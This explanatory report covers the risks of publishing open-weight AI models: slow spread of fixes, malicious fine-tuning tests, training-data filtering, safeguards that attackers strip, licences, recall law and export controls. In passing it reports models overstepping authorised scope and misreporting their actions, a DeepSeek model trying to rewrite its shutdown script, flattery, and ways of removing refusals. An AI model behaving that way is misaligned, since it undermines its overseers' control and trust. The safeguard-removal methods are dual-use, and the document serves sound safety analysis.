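For comparison, suppose that a provider switches all users of a hosted model within one day.

| Time since the fix | Downloaded copies still faulty | Hosted users still on the faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | 0% |
| 60 days | 65% | 0% |
| 180 days | 39% | 0% |
| 365 days | 31% | 0% |

After a year, 31% of holders still haven't updated, and almost all of them never will. Halving the delay to 30 days would lower that figure only to 30%, while cutting the share who never update from 30% to 10% would lower it to 11%. A developer mainly concerned about the long run should therefore put more effort into reaching additional holders than into hurrying those who would update anyway.

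Speed matters more for the harm done before copies are corrected. Over the first year, 1,000 downloaded copies would be faulty for a total of about 169,000 days, while 1,000 users of the hosted model would be exposed to the fault for a total of at most 1,000 days.

Derivatives lengthen the delay, since users of a fine-tune may have to wait for its maker to update first. If makers and users each update at the same rate as the holders above, 49% of these copies will eventually receive the repair (0.7 × 0.7), and about 55% will still be faulty after a year. With another intermediary, such as someone who quantizes the fine-tune, the share that eventually receives the repair drops to 34%.

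The calculation also assumes that nobody downloads the faulty version after the fix. If new downloads of it each month equalled 1% of the original number of copies, and none were updated, the year-end figure would rise from 31% to 43% of that number. But people also stop using some copies, as happened with many of the Ollama servers. Copies also differ greatly in importance, since one hospital's model may write thousands of letters a week while most downloads sit unused on a disk.

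## Fixing faults before publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls every copy, so before release it has to do much of the work that an API provider can put off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 because "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*).

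Tse and colleagues adapted to open-weight models a framework meant for all kinds of frontier models. In the original framework, developers manage moderate risks by identifying their customers, restricting what passes through the API and overseeing where people deploy the model, all of which require control of the running model. The open-weight version relies instead on measures that take effect before release or persist in the weights, and on help from those who handle the model afterwards.

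### A model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was dishonest and acted without permission. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it reported the actions it had taken.

OpenAI meant to offer the model through ChatGPT and Codex, on machines it controls. But it found the faults in internal tests, without relying on customers or usage logs. A developer planning to publish the weights could have run the same tests and made the same decision.

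Whether a developer hosts its model or releases the weights matters more when testing misses a fault. If downloaded copies stay faulty 169 times as long as hosted ones after a fix, an open-weight developer relying on testing alone would have to miss 1/169 as many faults as a hosted developer to keep exposure equally low, a far larger improvement than anyone can expect from better tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants development to be safe internally as well as when it ships a model to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A model can cause trouble before release, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it posted its results on GitHub.

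### Testing the version an attacker might make

OpenAI tested the version of GPT-6.1 Astra that it had built. An open-weight developer also has to consider versions that other people might build. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify.

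Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, an approach they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools, which train a model by rewarding the answers its trainers want.

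Researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking, using 264 practice puzzles.

They judged the results against the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already placed its closed model o3 below High in both fields, so they used it as a reference point.

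The biology version beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but scored lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data to address that weakness. On four further tests that the nonprofit SecureBio ran with OpenAI, the model scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing.

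Training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers supplied hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

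Two findings from this work contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found that the model did not reach High even after this training. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so publishing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download.

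The first conclusion depends on how hard OpenAI tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. They also suspect that restoring the hazardous text OpenAI filtered out of the original training data could help. The evidence for the second conclusion is probably stronger than it looks, because the team did not give the rival models the same extra training and so underestimated what attackers could do with them. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to publish the model, but it brought in SecureBio for part of the testing.

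Few other developers seem to do anything similar. In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers thoroughly test their models with the safeguards removed, and noted that Meta generally publishes no figures on dangerous capabilities for Llama. One reason may be that a fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and many settings, and trying every combination would take too much computing power.

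The same approach could catch more ordinary faults. Before publishing Llama, Meta could quantize it, fine-tune it on a few thousand harmless medical letters, and run its usual tests on the results. The tests would show whether a hospital that did the same would be likely to weaken the model's safeguards or make it confuse drug names more often. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers consider a range of likely derivatives in this way. This testing would take much less effort than imitating an attacker with a million-dollar budget.

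### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A little retraining can remove a model's refusals, but an attacker who wants knowledge the model never acquired has to teach the model that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full collection and filtered out documents related to biological threats for the others.

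The filter worked in two stages. A program searched every document for a list of specialist terms and passed the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then selected which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the search had flagged, including a good deal of harmless biology.

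The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They scored close to chance on questions about threat-related biology when the questions did not list possible answers.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on relevant scientific papers for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, usually after the model has processed a small batch of examples. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards the researchers had added after training.

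Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, so a hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on discharge letters would be unlikely to undo the protection by accident. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did, however, quickly disable circuit breaking, one of the best methods that developers apply after training. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity when the model handles a dangerous topic.

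Each 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is not much of an obstacle, but think good training data may be. Building the public datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000, and material on real threats would probably be harder to assemble. They do not know how much such data an attacker would need.

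Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the model can search on its own and explain what it finds. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model trained in a subject may search more effectively than one without that training, as human experts do, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

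Filtering seems to work for knowledge but much less well for behaviour. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that technical facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without knowing anything precise. If so, filtering would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering users or GPT-6.1 Astra from overstepping its instructions. It would not help much with the confused drug names either, since a model that mixes up two medicines probably needs more good text about them.

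Results from larger models are mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same halving, and found no clear difference in biology. Half the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from, which may explain why O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, and complain that developers seldom publish them.

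Hacking may be especially hard to filter out because so much of it is ordinary programming and persistence. In testing, for example, gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it lacked general skills. A developer that improves those skills for its customers will probably improve the model's hacking too, whatever it removes from the training data. Defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers, so a more thorough filter could also make the model less useful for protecting software.

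A developer has to decide on filtering before it trains a model, and may discover only at the end of a long run that the filter did not work. Correcting this could mean retraining the model from the beginning.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Adding a lasting safeguard to a finished model would be much cheaper, but most attempts have failed, apparently because fine-tuning tends to suppress the model's knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote research by Jain and others that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. Further training can remove the wrapper.

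Developers can strengthen a safeguard by simulating tampering while they train it, so that the model learns to keep the safeguard when someone tries to remove it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that theirs was the first method to withstand the demanding tests they ran. They used the method both to restrict knowledge about weapons and to preserve refusals.

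Two other groups, Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025, found that the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues cite these findings as part of their reason for leaving the method out of their own comparison, along with the large amount of computing power it needed.

The same has happened with many other defences. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report that their defences resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while tests by other people found that the best methods last several hundred training steps. Steps and examples are different units. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps amount to 4,800 examples, which is within the range that inventors report. But many defences fail within dozens of steps.

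Defences do worse in independent tests partly because the testers choose different attacks. Designers usually train and test a defence against a few kinds of tampering, and even a change in the fine-tuning settings can defeat a method that looked robust. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked protected models without changing the weights at all. Simple, well-known techniques raised the success rate of attacks from under 10% to between 16% and 96%.

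A safeguard that an expert can remove may still be worth having. It can stop a hospital from accidentally weakening its model, and it may put off people who lack the skill or patience to retrain one. But once one capable person removes it and publishes the result, others can use that version without needing the skill. Tamper resistance therefore protects against casual misuse only until a stripped version is easy to find, which may not take long for a popular model.

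Some researchers are trying to concentrate a dangerous ability in one part of a model during training, so that the developer can leave that part out when it publishes the rest. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small scale so far.

### A closed period before the weights go out

A developer can also put its model into use for a while before publishing the weights. During this period, the developer has all the powers of an API provider and can watch how people use the model, change it, and cancel the release if a serious problem turns up. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing larger and larger versions. Developers now more often widen access to a single model in stages.

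Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, the company cited the model's potential for both useful and harmful purposes and let vetted security partners test it first. It then opened the model to more users and offered it through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

GLM-5.3 came out of the closed period without robust safeguards, as Fasano and colleagues found, and with a tendency to ignore instructions, which Irregular reported about two months after publication. Z.ai may have known about these problems and judged them acceptable. Or its security partners may have missed the tendency to ignore instructions, since they have most reason to look for security problems, and the tendency may become obvious only once many people give the model long, varied jobs.

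Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights was also short. OpenAI, which had hundreds of millions of weekly users, recognised GPT-4o's flattery within about three days of starting the rollout. Anthropic took just over two weeks to find and fix the memory bug in Claude Code, and longer to deal with the other causes of complaint. A two-week trial would have caught GPT-4o's flattery but probably missed the Claude Code bug.

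A longer hosted trial would reveal more faults, but competitors may publish first, and researchers, hospitals and others who need to run the model themselves have to wait. The people who use a hosted trial also differ from those who will download the weights, so some faults will not appear however long the trial lasts.

A developer can give limited access to a model by letting only approved users download the weights, or by keeping some layers on its own servers so that nobody outside can run the whole model. Splitting a model makes it slower, because the two parts have to exchange data for every token, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues also discuss encrypting a model so that it works only with the developer's cooperation. The methods for doing this can handle tens of millions of parameters in practice, but leading models have hundreds of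 billions.

### When to publish and when to hold back

In November 2026, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework in which Tse and colleagues try to turn these options into a policy. The framework sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and follow-up |
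| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with safeguards | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or hosts the model while it evaluates publication |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspends or postpones the release |

To place a model, the developer considers what skilled users could make it do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could absorb the harm. The framework gives no formula for combining these factors, but it recommends a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's provider can watch users and block them. A model could therefore be safe enough to offer through an API but too dangerous to publish.

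Recent policies often include staged release, which means opening access gradually so that developers and defenders can follow how people adopt the model. Tse and colleagues cite *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the US company Thinking Machines Lab published in July 2026, as one source for this approach.

A developer can keep a model in the yellow zone indefinitely if it retains the weights. Once it publishes them, safety training is the developer's only remaining safeguard, and it can't restore limits on access if the risk turns out to be higher than it thought. If a published model later qualifies as red, the framework can only recommend responses by hosts, users and others.

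Under the framework, developers should also repeat their tests when the training data, training methods, design, tool use or type of release change significantly. This is sensible for a company preparing a new version but less useful for a model already in circulation, because other people make many of the changes and the developer may not hear of them.

### Old weights, new tools

A developer's work before release reflects what it knows at that time. The published weights then stay the same, while people keep finding better ways to use them. They give the model new tools, collect better training data, let it spend longer on each problem, or write programs that break a long task into steps. Casper and colleagues call abilities that a model already has but that ordinary tests don't bring out "capability overhang". They say researchers understand these poorly for open-weight models.

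The gpt-oss tests show how this could affect a release decision. The model did badly at hacking largely because it lost track of time, misused tools and gave up early. A better program around the model might compensate for some of those weaknesses without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues mention studies in which such programs improved results on similar problems by tracking progress and handing out subtasks. When they tried several extra methods themselves, they gained no more than four percentage points, so large gains were not easy to get in 2025. That does not show how much people could get from the same weights with the tools of 2026.

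OpenAI's safety margin in biology may also have been narrow. The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3 on several tests. OpenAI treated o3 as below the High threshold, but about three months later, by July 2025, it was treating ChatGPT Agent, which combines a model with a browser and other tools, as High. It did so as a precaution, without concluding that the system had definitely crossed the threshold.

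Data filtering also protects a model less over time if specialist training data become cheaper or easier to obtain, since the cost of data was the main obstacle O'Brien and colleagues identified. Safeguards added after training face new attacks, as well as old ones that nobody had thought to try on them. A published model has only the protection it was released with against all of these threats.

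While people learn to get more out of an old model, developers publish newer ones that are better to begin with. Someone looking for help with an attack would usually choose the newer model, so the old one adds less and less to the total danger. OpenAI used this reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with models that people could already download.

Comparisons of this kind can mislead when every developer makes them. If each of ten releases is only 3% more capable than the last, none looks like a significant step, but the tenth is 34% more capable than the model before the series began. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and said developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They expected that even small open-weight models could eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods.

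A developer can allow for later improvements in tools by leaving a margin between a model's score on a worst-case test and the dangerous level when it decides to publish. Suppose a model scores 60 and becomes dangerous at 75. If better tools add 5 points a year, the margin lasts three years, but if they add 15, it lasts one. The developer could learn the actual rate by repeating the test every year with the latest tools, but the result could guide only its next release, because it had already chosen the margin for this one.

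## What hosts, laws and defenders can still do after publication

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power over them, but others still have some. Companies store and run copies for users, governments can give those companies orders, and the owners of possible targets can make those targets harder to harm.

### Hosts and cloud companies

A company that stores or runs a model doesn't need the developer's permission to stop.

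| Action | Copies it affects | Copies it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A model library deletes the model's pages | New downloads from that site | Saved copies and other sites |
| The library blocks files identical to the deleted ones | Plain re-uploads to that site | Quantized, fine-tuned or slightly edited versions |
| A hosting company drops the model from its API | Everything its API customers do with that model | Other hosts and private machines |
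| A cloud company closes a customer's account | Everything that customer runs there | Other customers and private machines |

A library can block exact copies of a deleted model by computing a hash of each deleted file and refusing any upload with the same hash. This takes little compute, but changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and quantization changes nearly all the weights. To catch altered copies, the library would need much slower ancestry tests that compare the weights.

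A hosting company can also keep a faulty model and put filters around it. In late 2026 the research organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script during testing. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), this happened at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with filters active. Any company that serves the model could add its own filters without relying on the developer, and all its customers would benefit at once. However, the filters in Concordia's test only reduced the behaviour to almost a third of its unfiltered rate.

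Cloud companies that rent out chips know less about what they are running, because the customer loads the files and the company normally doesn't inspect them. The company can close an account after a complaint or a court order, which matters most for very large models. None of the four actions can reach the hospital that runs its Llama derivative on its own machine.

Hosts have mostly decided for themselves which models to carry, but in 2026 the US government considered pressuring them. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, described reports of a possible executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The administration was also considering imposing sanctions and adding Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, to the Entity List of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230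 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

### Use restrictions in licences

A licence can forbid particular uses of a model and require anyone who passes the model on to include the same terms. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), the Llama 4 licence requires people who distribute a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, keep an attribution notice, and start the new model's name with "Llama".

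Most open-weight models have no such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that about 21% of the models it sampled had an acceptable use policy, either in a custom licence or, for Google's Gemma models, in a separate document. DeepSeek mainly uses the MIT licence, which permits almost anything.

The legal force of the restrictions is also uncertain. Copyright protects works by human authors, and according to the same paper, weights are less likely to qualify than source code, although no court has settled the question. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a developer might have to rely on contract law. A contract could bind a company that accepted the terms on the official page, but someone who downloaded the files from a mirror may never have agreed to them.

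A restriction also has little effect if users of a derivative cannot tell that the restriction exists. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026; not the group that scanned Ollama servers) measured how quickly restrictions stop being visible. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses. They then followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of fine-tuning, merging, quantizing and other changes, and checked whether their licences still showed such a restriction.

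The share that did so halved about every 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, the share after h steps is

R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31),

which gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether someone could work out a descendant's position from its public records and those of its ancestors. After one step, this was possible for only 38% of models, mostly because the others had no usable licence information. The figure rose to around half for the next few steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because from there on, more than 80% of models lack the evidence needed for a judgement.

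The early losses matter more than the seven-step horizon because most model families on Hugging Face are wide and shallow, with a great many models one or two steps from their origin and few as far as seven.

Licence terms persisted better in software packages. Xu and colleagues followed packages with a strict open-source licence through PyPI, the main library for the Python language, and scored how restrictive the licences of dependent packages were. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. A Python program lists the packages it depends on in a form that other programs can read, whereas fine-tuning produces new weights with no such list. The comparison between packages and models is loose because the study measured different kinds of restriction in each, on different scales.

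A host could help by changing its upload rules. In a simulation, letting models without a licence inherit their ancestors' terms had no effect on the horizon until the host enforced the rule for more than half of them, because many families have no stated terms to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better. At 75% enforcement, the horizon rose from seven steps to about twenty on average, though individual simulations varied widely.

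Licence restrictions disappear even more often when someone builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically to prohibit uses such as surveillance carried over to the application only 4.2% of the time.

Xu and colleagues point out that a missing notice does not cancel the original terms. A developer that finds a large company breaking its licence can still threaten to sue, and can ask a host to remove a derivative that breaks the terms. Licences are therefore most useful against organisations that the developer can identify and locate, and that have something to lose.

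### Recall under EU law

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. The Commission may also request that the provider reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about harm across the EU. It can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request. If the Act classes the model as having systemic risk, because its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers during the dialogue to reduce that risk legally binding.

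Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme of these measures. The Commission "requests" them, but Article 101 lets it fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider that serves a model through an API can comply by switching the model off, but it is less clear what compliance would mean for downloaded weights. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, and recalling it means trying to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled.

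Withdrawing Llama would require Meta to delete its own pages and perhaps ask hosts to do the same. To recall it, Meta could also publish a warning, write to everyone who gave contact details before downloading, and ask hosting companies to shut the model down. The definition of a recall covers measures aimed at returning or disabling the model, so Meta might satisfy it without getting every copy back.

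Ordinary product recalls are incomplete too, because a car maker depends on owners to bring their cars in. But the car maker can trace most owners through registration records, whereas Meta cannot trace most of the people who have its weights, and those people can make more copies.

Article 93 also applies only to providers. If the Commission ordered a recall, Meta would have to act, but the hospital would have no duty under the article to delete its derivative. Private mirrors may also fall outside the rules. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the Act's definition of making a model available, which covers free supply, but only "in the course of a commercial activity". That probably includes a company that gives its weights away to attract customers, but not a hobbyist who re-uploads them.

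### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Commission could act against the makers of more derivatives if they counted as providers. Under its July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

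Few people come anywhere near this threshold. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. If the hospital fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens of discharge letters, it would need roughly six operations per weight per token:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹.

That is about 500,000 times too little. Removing a model's refusals can take even less, and quantizing it involves no training at all.

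The threshold spares small organisations paperwork meant for companies like Meta. But it also means almost nobody who publishes an uncensored model becomes its provider. The original developer is a provider but cannot change the uncensored copies. Other parts of the Act can still apply to a company that builds a product on such a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that existing governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

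### China's guidance

China's main safety framework covers the people who download models as well as those who publish them. TC260, a national standards committee, issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. According to a television interview republished as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the new version strengthens the security of open-source AI and its supply chain, and sets out what people are prohibited from doing when they download and use open models.

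The framework is guidance and is not binding in itself. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in the interview that regulators can still use it as a standard when they supervise companies. This gives a Chinese hospital or hosting company some reason to follow it, but someone running the same weights in Brazil has no comparable reason.

### Export controls

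A government order can quickly cut off access to a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*).

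In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the order's legal basis was plausible, though the facts were still unclear. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped its own service but not the use of copies already downloaded.

Governments have tended to leave published weights out of export controls. A January 2025 US rule restricted exports of the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published ones, as the LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox* notes. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

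China took a similar approach in October 2026, when it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website or an API. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for future open-source exports.

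These controls could reduce the number of powerful models that developers publish in future, but they could also hinder corrections. If the Chinese authorities required developers to get a licence before publishing a new version of a public model, foreign users of a faulty checkpoint would have to wait for the repaired one, even though the faulty one was exempt. American sanctions on Moonshot could also hinder corrections if they stopped US hosting companies from installing its fixes.

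### Whether a ban would work

Supporters of restrictions can argue that a ban would reduce a model's use even if copies remained. Most people get models from a few convenient services, and a government can fine or prosecute the companies that run them. If Hugging Face, Ollama and the large cloud companies dropped a model, a casual user would have to find an unfamiliar site, judge whether its files were safe, and perhaps buy hardware. 10a Labs found that the use of uncensored models grew as installation became easier, which suggests that many people would not make that effort.

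Opponents reply that the people who would bother include those who worry governments most. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper with nearly the same title as the LessWrong post, argues that restricting access alone moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It compares weights to encryption software, which crosses borders as easily as any other file, rather than to uranium centrifuges, which inspectors can look for because they are large machines that few factories can make.

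Commentators also disagree about what would replace banned models. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would push governments, universities and startups in other countries towards Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and relying more on the firms that provide access to models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban, but argues against exempting open models from rules on reducing risk. In the United States, a licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech (Vagle, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026).

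Khawam takes the middle position that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is the most discussed chokepoint. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes governing the chips that run models. Several countries would have to approve a restriction before anyone could activate it, logs would be public, and rules would expire unless renewed. Chip controls could limit the use of private copies of very large models, which no library can delete. They would do little about small models that run on laptops, or about chips that people already own.

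Both sides are probably right about different users. A ban enforced through hosts would mostly affect people who obey the law or take the easiest route, including hospitals and researchers with good reasons to use the model. Those are also the people an accidental fault harms, so a ban is a reasonable way to retire a model with such a fault, but a poor way to stop a capable attacker.

### Repairing the target

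The owner of a possible target can defend it without finding any copies of the model. If a model can break into a hospital's network through a flaw in the login software, patching that flaw closes the route to every attacker, whether they use an open-weight model, a stolen one or none.

Patches can spread as slowly as corrected weights. Very few of the Ollama servers in the scans of 2025 and 2026 installed security fixes. But the hospital has a strong incentive to protect its own network once it knows about the flaw, whereas an attacker has no reason to replace a model that works.

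The same approach works for accidental faults. The hospital could add a program that compares each drug name in a discharge letter with the patient's prescription record and stops the letter if they differ. Llama would still confuse the two drugs, but fewer patients would receive the wrong one.

One widely discussed defence in biology is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories often buy from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a company can check who the customer is and compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. Someone with a harmful design from an uncensored model would still have to get the material. Screening fails if the buyer finds a company that doesn't do it, splits an order in a way the software misses, or owns a machine that makes DNA.

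In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue for combining this kind of preparedness with technical safeguards and new standards. Unlike the other measures in this section, preparedness also works against private copies. But each kind of harm needs a separate defence, which takes time to build.

### The lag between closed and open models

Some of that time comes from the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed by four to seven months in hacking ability. They had trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

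AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and compared the release dates of models that did about equally well. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. A harder test used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

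During the lag, defenders with access to the best closed models can search their own software for flaws, write patches and get people to install them before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards.

A rough calculation shows how much the length of the lag matters. Suppose that finding a flaw and writing a patch takes three months, and that half of the remaining users install the patch every 60 days after that. With a lag of L months, the share still unprotected when an open model catches up is

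U(L) = 2^(−30(L − 3)/60).

| Lag | Users still unprotected |
|---|---|
| 10 months | 9% |
| 7 months | 25% |
| 4 months | 71% |

The installation rate is invented, but the pattern is the same for any similar rate. Finding and fixing the flaw takes a fixed amount of time, so for every month the lag shrinks, people have one month less to install the patch.

Policy can also shorten defenders' lead. The June order cut off their access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, about a sixth of a four-month lead.

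How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the ability being measured. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the end of that month. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done so before, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. But on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 of them on average.

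The institute warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. If the same lag had applied, open models would have caught up with them between August and November.

### Autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed models.

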